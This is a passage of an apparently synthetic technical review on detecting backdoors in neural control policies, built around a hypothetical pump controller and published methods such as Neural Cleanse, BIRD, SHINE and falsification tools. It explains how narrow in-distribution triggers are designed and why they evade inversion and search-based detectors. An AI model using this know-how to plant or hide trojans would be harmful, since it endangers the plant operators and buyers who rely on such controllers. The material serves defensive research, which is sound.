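# Detecting Trojans in Control Policies with Continuous States and Actions

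## Trojaned controllers and what a defender has to work with

A control policy is a function that takes measurements from a machine and returns commands to it, such as how far to open a valve or how much torque to apply to a joint. Engineers used to derive these functions by hand, but increasingly they train neural networks instead. They usually do this by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, mostly in simulation, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts the network to increase the reward. A trojan, also called a backdoor, is a behaviour that an attacker has hidden in the trained network. The machine runs normally until a certain pattern, called the trigger, appears in the network's inputs, and the network then issues the commands that the attacker chose.

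Training a good control policy takes a great deal of simulation and tuning, so practitioners increasingly take ready-made policies from vendors and public repositories, as Chen, Chin and colleagues observe in *Plan2Cleanse* (2026). The buyer then has to judge a network that somebody else trained. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, took the buyer's position. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues count 19,264 networks built for testing detectors, about half of them trojaned. Only 1,912 of these were reinforcement-learning agents, and only 240, all for one simulated navigation robot, had continuous readings and actions. In the wider literature, too, most detectors come from work on image classifiers or Atari games.

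### The policy and its loop

At time step t, the plant is in state sₜ, a list of state variables such as pressures, speeds and temperatures. The policy π maps this state to an action aₜ. The plant responds according to its physics and reaches a new state sₜ₊₁, which becomes the policy's next input. This cycle is called the closed loop, and each action in it changes the state that determines the next action.

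During training, a reward function scores each step. The training algorithm searches for the policy network parameters that maximize the expected value of the return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. Many algorithms also train a value network, which estimates the expected return from a given state. The controller does not need the value network in operation, so a vendor can deliver the policy without it.

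Some policies return a probability distribution over actions, and others return a single action. *UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) works with both, using the algorithm PPO to train the first kind and DDPG to train the second. For a valve, the distribution is usually a bell curve with a mean and a spread. A defender who can see the whole curve may notice that the spread has changed even though the valve is still in the right position. With a single-action policy, the defender sees only one number per step.

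In a hypothetical pump station, a controller acts once a second. It receives ten readings (tank level, inflow, outflow, two pressures, shaft speed, motor current, motor temperature, water temperature and vibration), each scaled from -1 to 1, and sets one valve anywhere between -1 (shut) and 1 (fully open). Someone has planted a trojan in the controller that fully opens the valve whenever the tank level is between 0.55 and 0.59, the water temperature between 0.30 and 0.34, and the vibration between -0.12 and -0.08, regardless of the other seven readings. None of these three ranges is near an alarm limit.

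### What makes a policy trojaned

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, give a compact definition in two parts. Write π for a clean policy, π′ for the trojaned one, g for the target behaviour, x for ordinary readings and T(x) for the same readings with the trigger inserted. Then

π′(x) ≈ π(x)

π′(T(x)) ≈ g(T(x))

For the pump, T overwrites three of the ten readings with values inside the bands, and g is the constant 1. The target behaviour can also be a whole way of acting, such as steering towards a hazard. The trigger can be a single set of readings, which Yu and colleagues call an instant trigger, or a sequence of readings, which they call a sequential trigger.

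The closeness marked by ≈ in the upper line can be measured in two ways. Ma and colleagues use the difference between the two policies' action distributions on untriggered states. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, use the difference in expected return. A trojaned pump controller could move its valve quite differently from a clean one, earn the same return, and count as perfectly stealthy by the criterion of Rathbun and colleagues. A detector that looks for odd valve movements in normal operation could catch that controller, but not one that is perfectly stealthy by the criterion of Ma and colleagues, because its action distribution in normal operation would match the clean controller's.

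The definition also does not give the buyer a test for trojans, because the buyer does not have π. It compares the delivered policy with a clean twin that may never have existed, and even two honest training runs with different random seeds give different networks.

It also needs a third condition. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019), the paper that began this line of work, requires that a normally trained policy perform about as well with the trigger as without it. Otherwise any weakness common to all controllers of a kind would count as a trojan. Even with that condition, trojaned networks are hard to tell from clean ones in practice. Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a major problem throughout TrojAI, because a badly trained network can look like a trojaned one. So can a sound network that receives an adversarial example, an input optimised after training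 to produce an error.

The usual measure for the lower line of the definition is the attack success rate, the share of triggered steps or runs in which the target behaviour occurs. With a finite set of actions, one counts exact matches. A continuous action will almost never equal the target exactly, so Ma and colleagues count a success when the action lands within 0.05 of it. By this measure, the pump trojan succeeds if the valve reaches 0.95. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, because a trojan that reliably drives the valve to 0.94 has a success rate of zero, although water leaves the tank almost as fast as it does at 0.95. Rathbun and colleagues avoid the cut-off by reporting the expected distance from the target action, which in this case is 0.06. The main measures for detectors are the false positive rate (the share of clean policies or time steps that a detector wrongly flags) and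 AUROC (the probability that it scores a random trojaned case above a random clean one).

### From Atari to continuous control

Kiourti and colleagues presented what they believed were the first trojans planted in deep reinforcement-learning agents during training. They used six Atari games, and the trigger was a small patch in the corner of the screen. Tampering with 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, was enough for an attack with a fixed target action. They then tried defences made for image classifiers. Activation clustering, which groups inputs by the activity they cause inside the network, missed the trojan. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a candidate trigger for each possible output, found the patch in a Breakout agent with one target action but failed on an agent whose trigger produced random actions.

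They did not test continuous outputs. They thought trojans with continuous outputs were probably possible, and warned that detecting them would require entirely new techniques because every known defence relied on discrete outputs.

The attack half of that forecast came true within a year. In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) planted trojans in the controller of a simulated self-driving car meant to smooth out traffic jams. The inputs were vehicle speeds and positions, the actions included accelerations, and the trigger was a particular combination of speeds and positions. When it occurred, the car braked and accelerated to cause congestion, or ran into the vehicle in front. In normal traffic, the trojaned controllers lost at most 1% of their cumulative reward. This is the closest published case to the pump. Ma and colleagues later reached attack success rates of 0.85, 0.99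 and 0.97 on three simulated robot tasks with continuous actions. Their trojans were less well hidden, as the same policies scored 0.82, 0.99 and 0.84 on the normal tasks, where 1 is the upper bound. Rathbun and colleagues transferred a trojan from simulation to a real wheeled robot, which accelerated into a collision at a crossing it otherwise handled safely.

### Triggers inside and outside normal operation

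An in-distribution trigger consists of readings that can occur in normal operation. An out-of-distribution trigger consists of readings that the network will accept but the plant does not produce, such as a water temperature of 1.7 on a scale that ends at 1. Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoors in DRL*, argue that in-distribution triggers are the greater threat, because the other kind requires the attacker to alter the signal between the sensor and the network, and few attackers have such access to a running system. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, similarly object that most attacks in the research exist only in simulation and assume reliable control over the observations. Their own trigger is a printed patch placed in view of a robot's camera. Anyone can put a strange object in front of a lens, so, at least for cameras, strange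 inputs depend less on signal tampering than Ashcraft and colleagues suggest. An attacker has fewer opportunities to do this with the ten scalar sensors in a pump station.

This distinction determines whether checking the inputs helps the defender. A simple range check stops the temperature of 1.7 but not the pump trojan, whose three bands lie well inside the normal range. Between these cases are combinations of readings that are individually normal but abnormal together, such as a high outflow with the valve shut, which only a joint check on the readings would stop.

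Ashcraft and colleagues point out that an in-distribution trigger is risky for the attacker because it may turn up in the buyer's acceptance tests or occur by chance in service. The pump example allows a rough estimate of how often chance would produce the trigger. Each band covers 0.04 of a range of 2, or 2%. If the readings were uniform and independent, all three would fall in their bands in one second out of 125,000, or about once every 35 hours. A fourth band of the same width would stretch that to 72 days. Real readings are neither uniform nor independent, and they tend to stay near the same value from one second to the next, so the true figure could be far from this. But a single second of open valve every day and a half could easily pass for noise.

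### Three positions for the defender

A defender who has the weights can compute how the action changes with each input, examine the network's internal activity, and retrain the network. Chen and colleagues compare nine defences, including their own, and list six as requiring the model's parameters. That overstates what detection alone needs, because the comparison treats detection and removal together. For example, *PolicyCleanse* (2022), a method for two-player games, is among the six, but it searches for a trigger only by playing against the suspect policy, and changes the weights only when repairing it. Other methods need more than the weights. Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, point out that an earlier defence, BIRD, requires the value network, which the buyer may never have received. Another detector on Chen and colleagues' list learns from a labelled collection of clean and trojaned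 agents, which nobody has for a one-off pump controller.

Often the vendor provides only a sealed box or an online interface. The defender can submit any ten readings and see the resulting valve position, but not how the network arrived at it. Chen and colleagues assume this level of access plus a simulator, which shows whether the plant can reach those readings and what happens afterwards. They expect simulators to become more available as industrial operators adopt digital twins, which are software models of a particular plant. The work of Rathbun and colleagues suggests some caution. In the attack they study, the simulator's developer plants the trojan by altering the effects of actions during training. A buyer who tests a policy in the simulator it came with may therefore be relying on a tool the attacker built.

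The remaining option is to monitor the policy while it runs and intervene when needed. Guo and Huang's defender cannot access the policy's parameters or value network and must judge each step without seeing later ones, but it can record normal runs in a clean environment beforehand. Yu and colleagues' method also needs statistics from clean runs. It uses the probability of every available action, so it would have to be redesigned for a policy that returns only a valve position.

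Clean data is data in which the trigger is absent, but the defender cannot be sure of this if the trigger is in-distribution. On the estimate above, a month of pump logs would contain about twenty triggered steps, and a monitor calibrated on those logs would treat those steps as normal.

### Where control departs from image classification

A traffic-sign classifier has a few dozen possible answers, and a defender can check how small a change to the image would force each one. The valve's setting is continuous, so it has no such list. A defender can divide its range into forty slices and treat each as a label, but neighbouring slices behave almost alike, so a method that looks for one label standing out from the rest has much less difference to detect.

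A small change is harder to define for sensor readings than for images. Pixels all share one scale, but the pump's readings are in metres, bars, amperes and degrees. Even after every reading is scaled to the interval from −1 to 1, the physical size of a change depends on the range chosen for each sensor. If the temperature sensor's range is 0 to 100 °C, a band of 0.04 is 2 °C wide; if the range is 0 to 40 °C, the same band is 0.8 °C wide. A search for the smallest trigger therefore depends on how the engineer configured the instruments. Wang and colleagues add that physical quantities such as speed naturally vary at random, and that most image-based defences rely on characteristics specific to images, so applying them to sensor values is not straightforward.

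A good controller should also react sharply to some inputs. If outlet pressure approaches the limit of the pipe, the controller may well be right to open the valve fully at once, based on one reading out of ten. A defender who finds a small region of readings in which the valve jumps to 1 has found either a trojan or a safety function, and cannot tell which from the network alone, without some knowledge of pumps.

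Finally, a wrong action does harm through its effect on the plant, which can take time, whereas a wrong label does harm at once. In Breakout, Kiourti and colleagues had to keep the trigger on the screen for 24 steps on average before the trojaned agent lost a life (a clean agent lasted 723). Yu and colleagues stress that the dynamics can amplify small shifts in behaviour into catastrophic outcomes. The dynamics can also cut an attack short. Opening the pump's valve drains the tank, and once the level drops below 0.55, the trigger disappears and the controller returns to normal. The attack success rate is then 100%, but the only damage is a slight dip in the water level. The same trojan could run the tank dry if its trigger depended only on readings that the valve does not affect.

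## Reconstructing the trigger from the policy network

In trigger inversion, a defender who holds the network runs an optimiser over its inputs to find a pattern that sets off the target behaviour. Reese and colleagues judge this arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as the networks grew, although it needs a lot of computing. They also found that moving a detector from one domain to another took the teams substantial work. Few of the programme's networks were controllers, so its results provide little evidence about how well the approach works on networks that control valves or joint torques.

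### The smallest patch that forces a label

Most inversion methods descend from *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), which was built for image classifiers. Making a clean network call every picture a stop sign requires changing a large part of each picture, but a small patch is enough if the network has a trojan whose target is "stop sign". Neural Cleanse therefore looks for a label that the network will give to every picture after a suspiciously small change.

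It overwrites part of an image x with a pattern Δ. A mask m, with entries between 0 (keep the pixel) and 1 (replace it), determines where:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

For each label y in turn, an optimiser adjusts m and Δ over a set of clean images to minimise

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ|m|

Here f is the network, ℓ is a loss that is small when the network outputs y, and |m| is the sum of the mask's entries. The weight λ controls how heavily large masks are penalized, and the program adjusts it during the search so that the patch still makes the network output y on more than 99% of the images. The search produces one mask size for each label.

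An outlier test then compares the sizes. It takes their median, measures how far each size lies from it, and takes the median of those distances, the median absolute deviation or MAD. Each label gets an anomaly index:

|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The test flags a label if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

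All six trojaned networks that Wang, Yao and colleagues tested had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts stayed below 2. However, on a face-recognition network with 1,283 labels, the method flagged 23 clean labels along with the attacker's target label, and the full search took 5.2 hours. In another network, the planted trigger covered 3,481 pixels, whereas the recovered one had a mask size of 311 and sat in a different part of the image. The method still correctly identified that network as trojaned, because any small patch that forces a label is evidence of a shortcut. But a defender who filters incoming images for the recovered patch could miss the attacker's trigger.

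Neural Cleanse is still a standard baseline. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), a study of vision encoders, runs it with the same mask penalty and outlier score, plus a term that favours smooth masks. Neural Cleanse assumes that triggers are small, but Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that a trigger can be a change of image style that alters almost every pixel. They search for a pattern in the network's internal features instead, and report an average detection accuracy of 93% on four image datasets, but like Neural Cleanse, their method loops over labels.

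*DF-LoGiT* (2026) describes a trojan in image networks that responds only when several patterns occur together. The original Neural Cleanse produced large masks that could force almost any label, so mask size no longer distinguished any one label from the rest. When the masks were limited to a small area, it gave the wrong label an anomaly index of 3.05. The pump trojan has a similar structure, since it activates only when all three readings are in their bands.

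### What continuous actions take away

A continuous action such as a valve position is not a label, but a defender can still adapt Neural Cleanse to it by picking a target action a* and replacing the loss ℓ with the distance |π(x′) − a*|. Rathbun and colleagues made the same substitution to adapt older attacks to continuous control, measuring distance from the target instead of checking for an exact match. *SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) therefore goes slightly too far in stating that Neural Cleanse cannot be applied to continuous actions.

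The defender then has to guess a*. The target actions in published trojans are often extreme, which makes guessing easier. Ma and colleagues targeted maximum torque on a pendulum and maximum forward or backward speed in a walking robot, and Rathbun and colleagues drove every action component to −1. For the pump, the defender could therefore run two searches, one for a fully open valve and one for a shut valve. For a robot, the number of extreme combinations doubles with every action component. The simulated ant in *PolicyCleanse* has 8 components, which give 256 combinations, and the humanoid has 17, which give 131,072. The target can also be less violent, as in *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), where it was to stand still for four steps, to within 0.01 on each action component.

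Even for the pump, where two searches may be enough, the outlier test doesn't work. The median of two mask sizes lies halfway between them, so both distances equal the MAD and the index is always 1/1.4826, or 0.67, which is below the threshold of 2. Slicing the valve's range more finely adds little, since neighbouring slices behave almost alike.

The mask penalty also depends on the sensors' scales. In the pendulum task, the policy's inputs are the cosine and sine of the angle, which range from −1 to 1, and the angular velocity, which ranges from −8 to 8. Suppose the sine and the velocity are both 0. The search can shift the velocity by 1 with a pattern of 8 and a mask of 0.125, but shifting the sine by 1 requires a mask of 1, which incurs eight times the penalty. The penalty therefore biases the search toward triggers in the velocity only because of its units.

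Counting the overwritten readings does not help much when there are so few of them. The pump trojan needs three readings, but a clean controller may open the valve fully in response to outlet pressure alone, as a safety function. Choosing the smallest mask would therefore lead the defender to the safety function instead of the trojan.

Neural Cleanse has done badly on control policies. In *BAFFLE*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) ran it on agents trained from poisoned datasets, nine for each of four tasks. Three tasks were simulated robots with continuous joint commands (Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Walker2D), and the fourth was lane-keeping in a driving simulator. The trigger for the robots was three velocity readings set to their median values. Neural Cleanse detected none of the Hopper or Half-Cheetah agents, one Walker2D agent and one lane-keeping agent, or two of the 36.

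Gong and colleagues explain that their trojan is untargeted. Once triggered, the agent does whatever a deliberately bad policy would do in its current state, so there is no single output for Neural Cleanse to search for. This is a good reason, but probably not the only one. Median velocities are very ordinary readings, and a few of the agents had hardly any trojan to find. One Hopper agent scored 496 without the trigger and 497 with it, while the best clean agent scored 3,559. The count also covers only trojaned agents, so it gives no false positive rate to compare with the two successes.

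### Other things to optimise

If the target action is unknown, the defender can search for a perturbation δ of the readings that has a large effect. The simplest effect to measure is how much the action changes. This also works for untargeted trojans because it does not require a particular target action.

A large change in action is not necessarily harmful, so a second approach searches for the δ that gives the lowest estimated return. The policy receives the altered readings x + δ while the plant remains in state x. A value network, usually written Q, takes x and the policy's action as inputs and estimates the return that will follow. The vendor's value network may be poisoned, but a defender with a simulator can train a new one for the suspect policy.

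A third approach measures the return in simulated runs instead of estimating it. *PolicyCleanse* does this with continuous actions, using an opponent's moves as the candidate trigger.

| Objective | Access needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in action, \|π(x + δ) − π(x)\| | Policy and a sample of normal readings; weights make the search much faster | Any steep response scores highly |
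| Lowest estimated value, Q(x, π(x + δ)) | Policy and a trustworthy value network | Errors in the value network can look like triggers |
| Lowest return in simulation | Queries to the policy and a simulator with a reward | Every candidate needs a run, or several |

All three need a limit on δ, so the scaling problem remains. They do remove the loop over labels.

### Turning the attacker's reward into evidence

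*BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) also uses a value network, but in the opposite direction. It relies on the fact that an attacker usually trains a trojan by giving the agent a very high reward for taking the target action when the trigger is present. The value network learns from those rewards too, so it comes to rate triggered states very highly, even though the agent does badly at the real task in them. If the vendor delivers this network with the policy, the defender can search for the perturbation that produces the most highly rated states.

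The search maximises the average of Q(s + Δ, π(s + Δ)) over the states that the policy visits. To avoid returning noise, it penalises the total size of Δ and also differences between neighbouring entries, because triggers in image-based games are usually compact patches. The method draws each entry of Δ from an adjustable probability distribution, scores the samples, and shifts the distribution towards those that score well. A small network can set the distribution separately for each state, which allows for triggers that move. Chen, Guo and colleagues use the value network only to score samples and do not follow its gradient, because doing so could produce a Δ that inflates the value network's output without changing the policy's actions.

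In the second stage, the defender tests whether the policy is trojaned. The defender runs the policy in a clean simulator and records its average real reward, then repeats the runs with Δ added to the policy's input at every step. The change in average reward, divided by the largest reward difference possible in the environment, gives a score from −1 to 1. A clean agent's value network reflects real reward, so its Δ should improve the agent's performance or leave it unchanged, while a trojaned agent's Δ should severely reduce performance. BIRD flags a policy that scores −0.9 or below, a threshold that assumes the policy is well trained.

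Chen, Guo and colleagues tested nine combinations of game and attack, with five trojaned and five clean policies for each. Four used Atari games and two used cooperative battles in StarCraft, all with discrete actions. The other three used two-player games between simulated bodies controlled by continuous joint commands: You-Shall-Not-Pass, Sumo-Humans and Run-To-Goal-Ants. In those three, the trigger was a sequence of moves by the opponent.

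The reported F1 scores combine the share of flagged policies that are trojaned with the share of trojaned policies that the method flags. The method scored 0.909 for Qbert and 1.000 for one of the StarCraft attacks, but 0.667 for You-Shall-Not-Pass. With five trojaned policies out of ten, a detector that flags every policy also scores 0.667. Other combinations of errors give the same score, but all include at least three wrong verdicts out of ten. The method still did better than judging the same triggers by size, which scored 0.263 even with a carefully tuned threshold.

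The trigger search seems to have worked better than the verdict. When Chen, Guo and colleagues reset the neurons that the recovered trigger activated most and retrained the five trojaned You-Shall-Not-Pass agents against it, their winning rate under the real trigger rose from 16.5% to 46.7%. Further training without the recovered trigger raised it only to 18.4%, so the recovered pattern must have had much in common with the planted one. The verdict may have been difficult partly because the agents won only 52.8% of their games without the trigger. In Breakout, the planted trigger cut the score from 298 to 8, which leaves a much larger gap between clean and trojaned policies.

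BIRD would need changes before it could examine the pump controller. Its neighbour penalty makes sense for pixels, but the pump's readings have no natural order. Tank level is listed first, and water temperature and vibration are ninth and tenth, so the penalty on a trigger that combines them depends on the arbitrary order of the list. A constant shift also does not suit this trigger, because adding 0.37 to the level moves a reading of 0.20 into the band but moves a reading of 0.60 far past it. The version of BIRD that chooses a different Δ for each state could handle this, although its published tests do not include such a case.

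The larger weakness is the assumption that the value network has learned to rate triggered states as unusually good. Rathbun and colleagues' attack doesn't change the rewards. It makes the agent's later actions misfire when the agent doesn't take the target action. The agent learns to take that action to avoid a loss, so there is no obvious reason for its value network to rate triggered states so highly. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) describes trojans that attackers add after honest training, when the value network has never encountered the trigger.

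### Starting from runs that went wrong

SHINE needs recordings of the agent failing, including some failures caused by the trigger, but it does not need a poisoned value network or a clean simulator. It first fits a model that predicts each run's total reward from its sequence of states and actions. The model gives every time step a weight, and the heavily weighted steps in the failed runs are the most likely places for a trigger.

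SHINE next looks for the readings that caused the action at the suspicious steps. It gives each reading a probability of being kept, sets the readings that aren't kept to zero, and feeds the result to the policy. An optimiser then removes as many readings as it can while keeping the action close to the original. For a continuous policy, SHINE measures closeness by the distance between the two actions. It averages the remaining readings over the suspicious steps and uses the result as the trigger. Finally, it retrains the policy to perform well when the trigger appears, while limiting how much the policy's behaviour in clean states can change.

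Yuan and colleagues tested the method on three Atari games, a StarCraft environment and the same three two-player games as BIRD. They scored the match between recovered and planted triggers from 0 to 1. In the games with continuous actions, the scores were 0.930, 0.973 and 0.981. For comparison, Neural Cleanse scored between 0.217 and 0.296 on the Atari games. Retraining raised the winning rate under attack from 17.9% to 48.2% in You-Shall-Not-Pass, from 10.4% to 32.4% in Sumo-Humans, and from 16.2% to 52.4% in Run-To-Goal-Ants. The rates after retraining were close to or above the rates without a trigger.

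These are the best inversion results on continuous actions, but SHINE does not determine whether a policy is trojaned, which is what a buyer needs to know. Yuan and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since a user can apply SHINE to any agent without choosing a detection threshold, and clean agents in the three two-player games stayed within about one percentage point of their original winning rates. They also acknowledge that it works only after the trigger has caused damage, although 20 failed runs were enough in Pong.

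The continuous tests were also fairly easy for the method. The trigger was an opponent standing still, and the opponent's position and movements always occupy the same places in the agent's observations. With the pump, SHINE might not get past its first stage, because opening the valve for one second lowers the tank level slightly and produces no failed run to explain. For triggers placed directly in the readings, Yuan and colleagues suggest discarding any candidate that covers more than about 5% of the inputs, to avoid false alarms. With ten sensors, this filter would reject every possible trigger, because even one sensor is 10% of the inputs.

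Inversion for continuous actions does not appear to have advanced much since. Attacks now target simulated robots and a real vehicle, but *Poison-then-Hide* and *DF-LoGiT* still apply inversion to image networks. *Plan2Cleanse*, the 2026 method for buyers without access to the weights, searches through simulated runs instead.

### A steep response can be legitimate

Inversion can return a real feature of the task instead of a planted trigger. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), Neural Cleanse reconstructed a "trigger" for the image class "airplane" that looked like an airplane. Reese and colleagues use "natural trojans" to mean shortcuts that networks learn from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. In a controller, the pattern that inversion returns is often part of good control.

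Suppose a clean pump controller aims for a tank level of 0.5 and sets the valve to 5 × (level − 0.5), up to the limits of −1 and 1. Engineers call the factor 5 the gain. If the level reading rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the valve moves by 1.0, half its full range. The controller is working correctly, even though a small change in one reading has had a large effect.

Suppose the trojaned controller follows the same rule whenever its trigger is absent. The level reads 0.50, the water temperature 0.20 and the vibration −0.20. Moving these readings to the nearest edges of the three bands takes shifts of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08, or 0.23 in total, and opens the valve to 1.0. Shifting the level alone by 0.20 also opens the valve to 1.0. A search that penalizes large changes will therefore return the level shift for both controllers and miss the trojan.

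Sweeping one reading at a time can rule out ordinary gain as the cause of a jump in the valve position. With the temperature held at 0.32 and the vibration at −0.10, the clean controller's valve rises steadily with the level, by 0.05 for every 0.01. The trojaned controller's valve jumps from 0.20 to 1.00 as the level rises from 0.54 to 0.55, a slope of 80 instead of 5. It stays at 1.00 until the level reaches 0.59, then falls back to 0.50 at 0.60. A sweep cannot rule out a safety function, because one may produce the same kind of jump.

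To distinguish a safety function from a trojan, the defender has to test whether the action helps. The defender should run the simulator twice, each time starting with the plant actually in the suspicious state, with the tank at 0.57, the water at 0.32 and the vibration at −0.10. The first run uses the policy's own action, and the second uses the action the policy would take just outside the suspicious region. If the pressure is near its limit, opening the valve protects the pipe, so the second run will have a lower reward. If the cause is a trojan, the open valve only wastes water, so the second run's reward will be at least as high as the first's.

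It matters that the plant itself is in that state. BIRD's test changes the policy's readings but leaves the plant where it was. If a defender did this to the clean pump controller with a level shift of 0.2, the controller would read the tank as fuller than it was and keep the level 0.2 too low. Its return would fall, and a clean controller would look trojaned. BIRD is less exposed to this error because it searches for readings that the value network rates highly, but a defender who combined its verdict with a search for the largest change in action would make it.

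Comparing runs also has limits. Because the pump trojan soon switches itself off, the two returns may differ by less than the ordinary variation between runs. The defender may need many starting states, or a measure that covers only the first few seconds of each run. If the search finds readings outside the plant's range, the defender has no real state to start from, and a range check on the inputs is the better remedy.

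## Searching simulated runs for hidden unsafe behaviour

In falsification, the defender specifies something the plant must never do, and a program searches simulated runs for one in which it happens. Engineers already test conventional controllers this way. The program needs only a simulator and the ability to query the policy, not the network's weights or a guess at the trigger.

### Turning a requirement into a number

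Engineers usually write the requirement in signal temporal logic, which combines inequalities with operators such as "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇), each over a stated interval of time. For the pump, a defender might write

□[0,600] (level < 0.6 → valve < 0.8)

At every second of a ten-minute run, if the tank level is below 0.6, the valve must be below 0.8. A clean controller that sets the valve to 5 × (level − 0.5) meets this requirement, because the valve setting only reaches 0.5 at a level of 0.6. The search keeps the outlet pressure well below its limit so that the safety function that protects the pipe stays off.

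Each run has a robustness value, which measures how far the run is from breaking the requirement. A negative value means a violation. The pump's requirement holds at a given second if the level is high enough or the valve is closed enough, so the value for that second is the larger of the margins level − 0.6 and 0.8 − valve. The run's value is the lowest of these per-second values.

Suppose the level peaks at 0.57 while the water temperature is 0.20. The valve is at 0.35, the margins are −0.03 and 0.45, and the run scores 0.45. If the temperature is instead 0.32 and the vibration is −0.10, the trojan opens the valve to 1. The margins become −0.03 and −0.20, and the run scores −0.03, which is a violation.

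A search can expose a trojan only if the defender's requirement forbids the harmful action or a consequence that the trojan produces. If the defender had only required the tank level to stay above 0, no search could have exposed this trojan, because it switches off when the level drops below 0.55.

An optimiser then searches for a run whose robustness value is below zero. It describes each run by a short list of numbers, such as the starting level, the inflow at several moments, the water temperature and the vibration. One common method, simulated annealing, changes these numbers slightly and simulates again. It keeps the change if the robustness value falls. If the value rises by Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a setting that the program gradually lowers. The search can therefore leave a local minimum early on, but accepts fewer increases later.

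The list can also include false sensor offsets, to look for triggers outside normal operation. This works for ten scalar readings, but *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024) points out that a realistic camera signal depends on where the vehicle is, so a program cannot choose it without running the simulation.

### Results on learned controllers

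An early benchmark gave mixed results. In *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022) trained reinforcement-learning controllers for nine industrial systems, including a car's cruise control, an engine's fuel control and a water tank. They searched for violations with two optimisers from each of two established toolboxes, Breach and S-TaLiRo. Each optimiser made 30 attempts on each controller, with up to 300 simulations per attempt.

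The two Breach optimisers broke one of the cruise controllers 25 and 16 times, while the S-TaLiRo optimisers never did. An engineer with only S-TaLiRo would have approved a controller that Breach could usually break. Against one of the lane-keeping controllers, all four optimisers succeeded at least 28 times. On the water tank, the system closest to the pump, neither Breach optimiser broke either learned controller. Those controllers may have been safe, or the searches may have missed unsafe behaviour. The benchmark contained no planted faults, so its results cannot show which.

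Later work has made the search faster. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, found that running the neural network took 79% of the search time on a simple self-driving task. Their tool, Synthify, first approximates the network with one linear formula per output, which is faster to run. It searches for violations with the formulas in control, and runs the real network only to check the violations it finds. If the real network is safe in such a run, Synthify adjusts the formulas and continues. It also splits a compound requirement into parts and switches between them, mostly at random, so that it doesn't spend the whole search on the easiest part.

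Shi and colleagues compared Synthify with PSY-TaLiRo, the Python version of S-TaLiRo, on eight systems. Synthify found a violation in every attempt, and PSY-TaLiRo in 54.5% of attempts. Synthify took 2.6 seconds on average to find one, 12.8 times faster than PSY-TaLiRo's 33.2 seconds. These averages cover only the five systems on which PSY-TaLiRo found any violations, and most of the gap comes from one of them, a platoon of four cars (1.0 second against 129.2). Without the platoon, Synthify was about three times faster. Shi and colleagues had also left out seven systems that had never violated a requirement in earlier experiments, so the controllers they tested were already known to be breakable.

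The linear stand-in makes trojans harder to find. If it were fitted to ordinary runs of the trojaned pump controller, it would be close to 5 × (level − 0.5) and would not reproduce the trigger's effect. The search would classify triggered states as safe, so Synthify would never run the real network on them. Synthify only corrects the opposite error, in which the stand-in is unsafe and the network is safe.

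Elimelech and colleagues avoid stand-ins. Their program keeps a collection of simulated environments, each with the run that the controller produced in it. It repeatedly makes a small change to one environment and recomputes only the part of the run that the change affects. Its search method comes from robot motion planning, so it can explore the space of environments without a robustness value. They report that it outperformed the alternatives on a simulated car that steers around obstacles. S-TaLiRo remains a standard tool in industrial control. In *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025) used it to test eight systems under conventional and learned control, and they argue that existing methods often miss faults in the learned versions.

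### A narrow trigger leaves no slope to follow

Neither Song and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues planted trojans in their controllers, and a trojan is harder to find than most faults. A badly tuned controller usually gets worse gradually as conditions move towards the dangerous region, so the optimiser can follow the falling robustness value to the failure. A trojan with a sharply bounded trigger region causes no gradual fall outside that region, so the optimiser has no decline to follow towards it.

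In the pump example, with the level at 0.57, the run scores 0.45 at water temperatures of 0.20 and 0.29. At 0.32, which is inside the temperature band, it still scores 0.45 unless the vibration is in its band too. The score does not change with temperature or vibration until both are in their bands, when it drops to −0.03.

The controller opens the valve further as the tank fills, so the value falls steadily from 0.80 at a level of 0.50 to a minimum of 0.05 at 0.65. An optimiser will follow this slope to a level of 0.65 and keep trying small variations there, outside the trigger's band of 0.55 to 0.59.

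A search with no slope to follow depends on luck. Suppose the temperature and vibration stay constant during each run, while the level passes through its whole band. A run then triggers the trojan if the temperature and vibration are both in their bands, which happens in one run out of 2,500 if the program chooses them uniformly. In 300 runs, the budget in Song and colleagues' benchmark, the chance of triggering it at least once is about 11%. If the trigger included a fourth band of the same width, on another constant reading, the chance would be 0.24%. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence against a trojan this narrow, and ruling it out would take a proof that covers every state.

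### Training an opponent to find the trigger

Two methods are designed specifically to detect trojans, and their developers tested both mainly on simulated bodies with continuous joint commands. The target was *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021), an attack on two-player games. It trains an agent to play normally until its opponent makes certain moves, and then to try to lose as quickly as possible. The agent needs to lose quickly because its network has a limited memory of the trigger. The attacker does not tamper with any sensor, since the agent observes the opponent's moves as part of normal play.

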